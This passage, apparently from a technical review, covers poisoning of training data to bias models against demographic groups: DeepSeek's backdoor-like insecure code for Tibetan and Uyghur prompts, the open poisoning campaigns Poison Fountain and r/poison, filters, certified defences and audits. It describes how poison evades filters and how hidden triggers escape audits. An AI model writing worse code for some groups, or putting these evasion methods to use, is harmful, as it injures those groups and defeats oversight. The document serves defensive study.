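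CrowdStrike describes the Tibetan result as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or eight percentage points, when calculated from the rounded figures. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, with a margin of error of at least five points either way. If the true rate were 19%, chance would produce a result this high in only about one version in a thousand, so it is unlikely to be a fluke even among 121 versions. Similar results for related names strengthen the evidence, although CrowdStrike gives no exact rates for Uyghurs or Falun Gong. A language model scored the answers, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

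In a further test, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. Every attempt had severe flaws, and in the example they describe, anyone could open the administrator's page and read users' data. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike observed the bias when it ran the published parameters of DeepSeek's model without the company's app or any outside filter, so the bias is in the model itself. In some refusals, the model planned the code in detail before declining to write it. Its outward behavior resembles a group-conditional backdoor, since a test without the sensitive names would not reveal the bias.

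CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. The model could then have learned to associate these names with something bad and behaved worse in general when they appeared. Researchers call such spillover from narrow training "emergent misalignment". More simply, training the model to refuse such requests may also have made it do worse work when it did not refuse. The web text the model learned from may also pair these names with conflict far more often than with competent software.

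Some of the code in the published example for the Tibetan financial institution was invalid and would not have run. This counts against sabotage, because a saboteur who wanted a way into Tibetan computer systems would want working code that hides a weakness.

If the insecure code was an unforeseen side effect of political training, it is ordinary bias, even though DeepSeek deliberately shaped how its model speaks about these groups. If DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, the case would be closer to masking. CrowdStrike's results do not rule out this second possibility.

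The OECD's incident monitor lists CrowdStrike's finding as harm that has already occurred, although the AI-generated explanation in its entry, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), describes the intent and full consequences as speculative. "Harm" seems too strong, because CrowdStrike wrote the prompts itself and its report does not identify any Tibetan or Uyghur organisation that was harmed by using such code. The monitor also links to a September news report of "nearly twice as many flaws" for certain groups, a larger effect than CrowdStrike claimed in its report two months later.

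### Campaigns to damage every model

In 2026 some opponents of AI began to poison data openly. Poison Fountain, a project started in January, gives website owners links to hide in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and states, "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an anonymous source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

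The Reddit group r/poison had gained 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd falsehoods in the style of ordinary conversation and hope that AI systems will absorb them. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that after posts claimed Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the claim. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the group was clearly satire.

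The DuckDuckGo summary probably came from search results rather than training, because it concerned a specific recent date and the error appears to have been corrected without any report of a new model. The incident is a small example of a data void, since only the pranksters had written about the president having rabies. It is unknown whether either campaign has affected a model's training.

Both campaigns are attempted availability attacks, aimed at everyone. Faulty code does not affect women or Muslims in particular, and neither campaign states an aim involving a demographic group. Someone with such an aim could use the same methods. A group that can plant a false story about a president in an AI summary could try to plant one about immigrants.

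### Credit, hiring, policing and medicine

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed credit, hiring, policing or medical system to harm or favour a demographic group. No complete register of such attacks exists, so there may be a little-known case. The OECD's AI incidents monitor links its entries to news articles, so it is unlikely to include attacks unknown to journalists.

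Attacks that poison data to bias a model for or against a group may be rare outside the laboratory. Outsiders can add to public training data by posting on Reddit, but they can seldom alter a bank's loan records. Insiders can alter those records, but few have a reason to bias a model against a whole group. A corrupt loan officer who wants to help a friend can just approve the loan. A prejudiced employer may not need to poison the training data, because past hiring decisions are often biased enough already. Where outsiders have traced unequal treatment to its source, they have found causes other than poisoning, as with the American health score that used cost as a proxy for need.

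Attacks may also go unnoticed. People spotted the problems with Tay, Grok and DuckDuckGo's summary because the output was public. Someone refused a loan sees only their own refusal, and only the lender can compare thousands of them. A lender that discovers tampering may prefer to correct the records without disclosing it. If someone poisons a government agency's model to discredit the agency, the attack may be recorded as ordinary bias.

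The lack of confirmed cases says little about which explanation is right. If $n$ attacks have happened and each has an independent probability $d$ of becoming publicly confirmed, the probability that none has is

$$(1-d)^n.$$

| Chance that an attack becomes publicly confirmed | Attacks needed before silence has a probability below 5% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

*Calculated from the formula. Nobody knows the real chance of confirmation.*

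If each attack had a one-in-twenty chance of being confirmed, several dozen could have happened worldwide without any confirmed cases. The lack of confirmed cases would be hard to explain if there had been thousands of attacks, unless confirmation were extremely unlikely.

Both explanations are probably true: attacks are few, and most would go unnoticed. The argument that they are few rests on motive and access, and it is stronger for outsiders than for insiders. The Grok incident shows the risk from insiders. By xAI's own account, someone got a political change past the company's review process, and it came to light because the chatbot kept bringing up the subject. Users would not have seen a change to a column of loan outcomes in the same way.

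## Defences and their limits

Developers can defend against poisoning before they receive the data, while preparing it, during training, after training, or once someone has found harm. No defence tested so far stops every attack, and some hurt the groups they are meant to protect.

### Controlling who can contribute

To make label flipping harder, a hospital can have three annotators label every image independently and keep the majority's answer. Suppose a share $f$ of the annotators are malicious and mark every woman with pneumonia as healthy, while the rest make no mistakes. With one annotator per image, the attackers flip a share $f$ of the women's positive labels. With three, they flip

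$$3f^2(1-f) + f^3.$$

A hospital can limit label flipping by having three annotators label each example and taking the majority vote. If 10% of the annotators are malicious, the vote reduces the share of flipped labels from 10% to 2.8%. If 25% are malicious, the share falls only to 16%, and at 50% the vote gives no protection. The hospital also pays for three times as much labelling.

Voting does not stop someone from editing the file afterwards. To prevent that, the hospital needs to require a second person to approve every change, and it needs a way to stop anyone from bypassing this rule, as someone reportedly did with Grok's system prompt.

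Limits on how much one person may contribute work best against attacks that need a lot of data. In the loan example, a 1% limit would still let one person supply ten records in a thousand, but the attack that cancels an equal-opportunity constraint needs to change only five. On the open web, one person can also hold many accounts. None of these controls stops correctly labelled poison, such as the altered face photographs or the real defendants' records that attackers selected from COMPAS.

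### Filters that remove suspicious records

Most filters assume that poisoned records differ from clean ones in some measurable way. Jagielski and colleagues tested four of them against subpopulation attacks.

- TRIM trains a model, keeps the records with the lowest loss, and trains again on those. It repeats this until the selection stops changing.
- SEVER computes each record's gradient, which describes how the record pushes on the model's parameters. It finds the direction $v$ in which these pushes vary most, gives each record the score $\big((g_i - \bar{g}) \cdot v\big)^2$, where $g_i$ is its gradient and $\bar{g}$ the average, and removes the highest scorers.
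- Activation clustering groups records by their internal representations in the network and removes clusters that look anomalous.
- Spectral signatures looks for the direction of greatest variation too, but among the internal representations instead of the gradients.

TRIM and SEVER were built to stop attacks on overall accuracy, and the other two defences to stop backdoors. The researchers gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned records, which a real defender would not know.

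| Poisoned records per genuine group member | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

*Rise in error on the targeted group, in percentage points, for a small face model. Each figure is an average over four badly damaged groups, calculated from the results of Jagielski and colleagues.*

Both filters reduced the damage on average, but a defender could not rely on them to protect any particular group. At a rate of 2, TRIM removed all 48 points of damage to one group but increased the damage to another from 24 points to 26. The averages probably overstate the filters' benefit, because the researchers picked the groups that the undefended attack had hit hardest, and some of these would have shown less damage on a second training run even without a filter. On film reviews, TRIM did not help the smaller language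 model and reduced the damage to the larger one by only about 8%.

The two backdoor filters did worse.

| Data | Filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22 | 19 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45% | 15% | 22 | 29 |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 45% | 31.1% | 51 | 48 |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13% | 15% | 51 | 52 |

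*Damage to the worst-hit group in percentage points, from Jagielski and colleagues.*

On the film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the data and found 13% of the poison, which is no better than deleting reviews at random. The result on the photographs is more worrying, because activation clustering found every poisoned one, yet the group's error was still 19 points above the clean model's. Activation clustering also removed about 1,800 of the 7,000 training photographs, of which only a few dozen were poisoned. Since no poison was left, the extra error must come from the missing photographs, apart from chance differences between training runs.

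Newer filters may work better. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with poisoned labels and trigger images in which versions of these two backdoor filters failed, but a later method, SPECTRE, had moderate to high success. That attack used a trigger, so the result may not apply to attacks that flip labels for one demographic group.

### When no filter can work

Jagielski and colleagues proved that, for some learners, an attacker can defeat any purely algorithmic defence. They assumed that the population consists of non-overlapping groups, that the learner knows which group each record belongs to, and that there are two possible labels. They also assumed that the learner gives everyone in a group the same label, based only on that group's training labels. Nearest-neighbour models, which copy the labels of the most similar records, behave roughly like this, and so do mixture models,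 which treat the data as a blend of several clusters.

The attacker copies every record in the smallest group and adds the copies to the data with their labels reversed, so the group has equal numbers of each label. If the genuine records had carried the opposite labels and the attacker had done the same thing, the training set would be identical. No calculation on the data can distinguish the two cases, so the learner can only guess which labels are genuine.

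In a dataset of $n$ records, the smallest of $k$ groups has at most $n/k$ members, so the attack never needs more than $n/k$ poisoned records and usually needs far fewer. If one group makes up 1% of the population, there is a more than 99% chance that an attack on a training set of 1,000 records needs no more than 20 poisoned ones.

Neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly, and the theorem does not account for human help. Someone who knows the true labels of even a few members of the group can break the tie, but only if they know which group to check.

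TRIM can fail in a similar way with an ordinary linear model. In an artificial example by Jagielski and colleagues, a group had 20 genuine records and the attacker added 30 with the opposite label. The model fitted the poisoned majority, so the genuine records had high losses. TRIM removed them and kept the poisoned records, which made the bias worse.

### How filters can harm small groups

A filter can go wrong in this way even when nobody has poisoned the data. Suppose one feature of the loan applications has the same spread in both groups, but B's average is 1.5 standard deviations higher than A's. With 900 applicants from A and 100 from B, the overall average lies close to A's. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, a filter that removes the 10% of records furthest from the overall average drops about 68 records from A and 33 from B, which is 7.5% of A's records and a third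 of B's.

The effect on the model depends on which of B's records the filter removes. If it removes equal shares of B's good and bad applicants, the balance of labels stays the same and the main harm is a smaller sample. If it removes a third of the good applicants and none of the bad ones, the effect is the same as if an insider had deleted those records. An applicant from B then needs a 0.6 probability of being good to be approved, up from 0.5, the same increase as if an attacker had flipped a sixth of B's positive labels. Filters that drop high-loss records are especially likely to do this, because good applicants from a group that the model already underrates have a high loss.

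Two studies tested how filters treat minorities. *FairOD* (2020) found that an outlier detector gave a minority higher outlier scores as the difference in size between the groups grew. *Picket* (2020) measured how many clean records filters removed from each group. It corrupted 20% of the records in two demographic datasets, one of them Adult, and then used several filters to remove 20%. With the paper's own filter, the shares of clean records retained for the majority and the minority mostly differed by less than five percentage points. Some of the other filters favoured the majority on certain attributes. The corruption was random or systematic noise, so a deliberate attack on the minority could produce larger differences.

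A filter can also do more damage than the attack. In *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) poisoned a linear model trained on the Adult dataset under an equal-opportunity constraint. Their attack adds the records that a fair model fits worst. At a poisoning rate of 10%, one version cut accuracy from 81% to 77%. A filter that removed records far from their nearest neighbours then reduced accuracy to 66%.

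### Filtering within each group

Xu and colleagues proposed a filter that compares people only with others of the same group and label. Within each of these subsets, it finds the direction in which the records vary most and marks the most extreme tenth at each end as a candidate set for removal. It then retrains the model without each candidate set in turn, tests it on clean validation data, and deletes the set whose removal most improves a combined score for accuracy and fairness. With two groups and two labels, each round takes eight training runs.

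| Defence | Accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 81.7% | 0.037 |
| None | 78.8% | 0.240 |
| SEVER | 76.5% | 0.073 |
| Filtering within groups | 80.2% | 0.055 |

*Results on Adult at a poisoning rate of 15%, except in the first row, from Xu and colleagues. The attacker kept the poison close to the centre of its group to evade the new filter.*

This is one of the more encouraging results for a defence against fairness attacks, but the same method helped little on COMPAS. Averaged over five attacks at the same rate, it narrowed the gap between a racial group's true positive rate and the overall rate from 0.17 to 0.15 and raised accuracy from 65% to 66%.

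The theory behind the filter covers only poison that lies far from the genuine records. With one poisoned record for every ten genuine ones in a group, the proof applies when the centres of the poisoned and genuine records are at least 3.7 standard deviations apart, and with fewer poisoned records the distance must be greater. Xu and colleagues argue that closer poison has limited influence on the model, but mislabelled copies of real people's records can be both close and harmful.

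The method also needs enough clean validation data for each group, and getting that data is a large part of the problem.

### Filtering text for language models

Filters for web text screen for poor quality rather than poison, so an attacker can get past them by posting more comments or writing better ones. Having another model rewrite the text does little against planted opinions, as Graf and colleagues found, because a rewrite that keeps a document's meaning also keeps its slant.

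Slanted instruction examples are sometimes easier to catch, because a slanted reply is often a poor answer to the question. Yan and colleagues had a model rate the training examples and found that dropping the low-rated ones was an effective defence. But Draganov and colleagues reported in 2026 that their attack, which made models favour a country, religion or leader, still worked after a different model had paraphrased every example. Checking each text for biased content will not find poison that can survive paraphrasing.

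Testing the finished model for every possible trigger becomes impractical if triggers can be longer than one token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trying every token in 20 prompts takes a million queries, which is feasible for a developer, but trying every pair of tokens takes 50 billion. If a backdoor works on only one group, the tester must also use prompts that concern that group.

### Training that tolerates some corruption

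A developer who can't find the poison can try to limit its effect. One idea is to choose a type of model that is hard to poison, such as the decision trees that resisted the attack of Solans and colleagues. But the later attack by Chan and Tong worked on decision trees too, though it also made them much less accurate.

Certified methods come with a proven limit on the harm an attacker can do. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, considered an attacker who sees all the training data and changes the recorded group of any share $\eta$ of the people. A learner that enforces fairness on the altered records may choose a model that is unfair to the real groups. Their method therefore adds a requirement that the model approve a minimum number of people in each recorded group, so that a few false entries can't change any group's approval rate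 by much. It also relaxes the fairness requirement slightly so that the learner can still choose the best fair model.

With enough data, the chosen model's error rate is at most about $2\eta$ above that of the best fair model. Its approval ratio is at least about

$$\tau - \frac{8\eta\tau}{\lambda - 2\eta},$$

where $\tau$ is the ratio the developer asked for. The constant $\lambda$ is a lower limit on the share of the whole population that belongs to any one group and gets approved by the best fair model. If B makes up 10% of applicants and that model approves half of them, $\lambda$ is 0.05.

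| Recorded groups changed | $\lambda = 0.05$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 0.5% | no guarantee | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 1% | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.52 |

*Guaranteed approval ratio for a target of 0.8, calculated from the formula.*

The guarantee disappears once $\eta$ reaches a tenth of $\lambda$. For B, that means five altered records in a thousand, the same number that cancelled the equal-opportunity constraint in the loan example. The proof is significant because it covers attackers who choose their victims, but it guarantees almost no protection for a small minority.

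Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Celis and colleagues proved that without a lower limit such as $\lambda$, no algorithm can guarantee both useful accuracy and useful fairness, however few records the attacker changes. They also proved that no algorithm can keep the loss of fairness below roughly $\eta/(10\lambda)$ for a small group without giving up much more accuracy. The bound their own method guarantees is about 80 times higher, so a better method might guarantee a much smaller loss.

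The method did better in practice than its proof guarantees. Celis and colleagues tested it on COMPAS, with men and women as the groups, and altered 3.5% of the sex entries. The unconstrained model had an approval ratio of 0.80 and 67% accuracy. Against two attackers, their method reached ratios of 0.92 and 0.91, with 60% and 61% accuracy. Women are only about a fifth of the people in COMPAS, so the proof gives no guarantee when 3.5% of entries are altered, and the evidence at that rate is only experimental. The researchers also say their two attackers were not the worst possible.

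The main guarantee covers false group entries, although Celis and colleagues extend it to attackers who also change features and labels. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) also addresses flipped labels, by adjusting the training data before fair training begins. This adjustment improved accuracy at a similar level of fairness when 10% of one group's labels were flipped in artificial data, but the paper calls the result preliminary.

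### Training against simulated attacks

Zeng and colleagues designed a defence against their own attack on face models. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each photograph in whatever way makes the model most unfair. The model then learns from the altered photographs, with both sexes given equal weight. Learning to stay fair on these photographs should also make it less sensitive to the attacker's alterations.

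| Task and photographs | Gap before attack | Gap after attack | Gap with defence | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness, CelebA | 0.009 | 0.451 | 0.182 | 68.8% | 75.9% |
| Smiling, CelebA | 0.018 | 0.127 | 0.062 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Age, CelebA | 0.029 | 0.313 | 0.128 | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Age, FairFace | 0.065 | 0.328 | 0.143 | 72.5% | 66.5% |

*Statistical parity gap and balanced accuracy of a small network under the domain-level attack, from Zeng and colleagues.*

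The defence removed between half and two thirds of the gap in these four tests. Accuracy improved in three and fell by six points in the fourth. The remaining gaps were at least twice as large as those of the clean models, and about 20 times as large for attractiveness. The researchers also gave the defence the same limit on pixel changes as the attacker, an advantage it would lack in practice. They did not test an attacker who adapted to the defence.

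### How many people an audit needs

An audit by group can find harm that filters and robust training have missed, provided that it includes enough people. Suppose a lender knows that its clean model wrongly refuses 20% of B's good applicants, and wants to find out whether the rate has risen. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If $e_0$ is the old rate and $e_1$ the new one, the standard formula for the number of good applicants it must check is

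$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{e_0(1-e_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}}{e_1 - e_0}\right)^2.$$

Only one applicant in 20 is both good and from B, so a random sample of all applicants has to be 20 times larger.

| Wrongful refusals rise from 20% to | Good applicants from B | Random sample of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2,530 | 50,600 |
| 25% | 420 | 8,400 |
| 30% | 110 | 2,200 |
| 44% | 20 | 400 |

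*Approximate numbers, calculated from the formula.*

The attack in the first section, which raised wrongful refusals to 44%, is easy to detect. Halving the rise in errors roughly quadruples the sample an auditor needs to detect it, so an attacker who accepts a smaller effect can go unnoticed when the targeted group is small. The test set in Kulkarni and colleagues' X-ray study had only 50 images of people over 80. Even if all 50 had shown pneumonia and the clean model had missed 20% of them, an auditor could have reliably detected only a rise of 15 percentage points or more in the share missed.

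Checking many groups requires even larger samples. An auditor who checks 17 independent groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, has a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that overall chance to 5% roughly doubles the sample needed to detect a rise from 20% to 25%, to about 860 good applicants in each group.

### What defeats an audit

Many datasets do not record race, sex or age, so the auditor has to guess who belongs to which group. Suppose group A has 900 applicants, group B has 100, and a program guesses correctly for 90% of the people in each. It puts 90 people from B in B, but also 90 from A. Half of the people it labels B are therefore from A, and a gap of five percentage points between the groups appears as about 2.4. The auditor needs about four times as many people to detect it. The smaller the group, the larger the share of people wrongly assigned to it.

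A hidden trigger also makes the average harm to a group smaller, because it affects few applicants. Suppose a backdoored model refuses every good applicant from B who asks for a sum ending in 37 cents, and treats everyone else normally. If one application in 100 has such a sum, B's rate of wrongful refusals rises only from 20% to 20.8%. Detecting that increase takes about 15,600 good applicants from B. If the trigger never occurs in the test data, no sample is large enough. With the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, the auditor has no realistic chance of finding the trigger by experiment.

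An attacker may also tamper with the data used to audit a model. A bound from Blum and colleagues implies that an attacker who controls 1% of that data can shift the measured approval rate of a group that makes up 10% of the population by up to nine percentage points. That is enough to hide a real gap between groups or make a fair model look unfair.

### Repairing a poisoned model

If the owner can find the poisoned records, the simplest repair is to delete or correct them and retrain the model. Otherwise, the repair depends on what the attack did.

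Random label flipping is unusually easy to repair because it leaves the ranking of patients intact. If an attacker has flipped a quarter of women's pneumonia labels, lowering an ideal model's threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.375 restores the correct decisions without retraining. The hospital needs correct labels for a sample of women to find the right threshold, and must know each patient's sex to apply it. An employer in the United States could not use this repair in a hiring test, because federal law forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex. The repair also doesn't help if the attacker targeted particular kinds of patient, because the ranking will have changed.

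Adding a fairness constraint to a model trained on poisoned data can make the model less fair. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns that standard methods for reducing bias can increase inequality if labels are less accurate for one group than for another. In the loan example, the poisoned model approves 28 of B's 50 good applicants, and the attacker has marked the other 22 as bad. B's true positive rate in these records is therefore 100%, compared with 90% for A, so B appears to have the advantage. Applying a constraint that equalises the two rates may lead the model to refuse three more good applicants from B, which would widen the real gap in true positive rates from 0.34 to 0.40.

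Training a model to be fair may make it more vulnerable to later attacks, both poisoning and evasion. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of how defences against one risk affect others, evasion is easier because fair training leaves people closer to the decision boundary.

Some repair methods delete records until the remaining data look fair. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Trusting Fair Data*, point out that removing an entire group can improve the measured result. If a lender deletes every record from one group, it can no longer measure a gap between that group and others, and its model is trained on no data about that group. Duong and Conrad therefore require every group to stay in the data, and search for the best compromises between the measured unfairness and the number of records deleted.

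The order of the steps also matters. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) combined poison filtering, duplicate removal and a fairness repair. On census data, the result was less fair when the repair came first, because the later steps changed the data it had balanced. An owner should therefore filter before repairing, then check how many members of each group remain.
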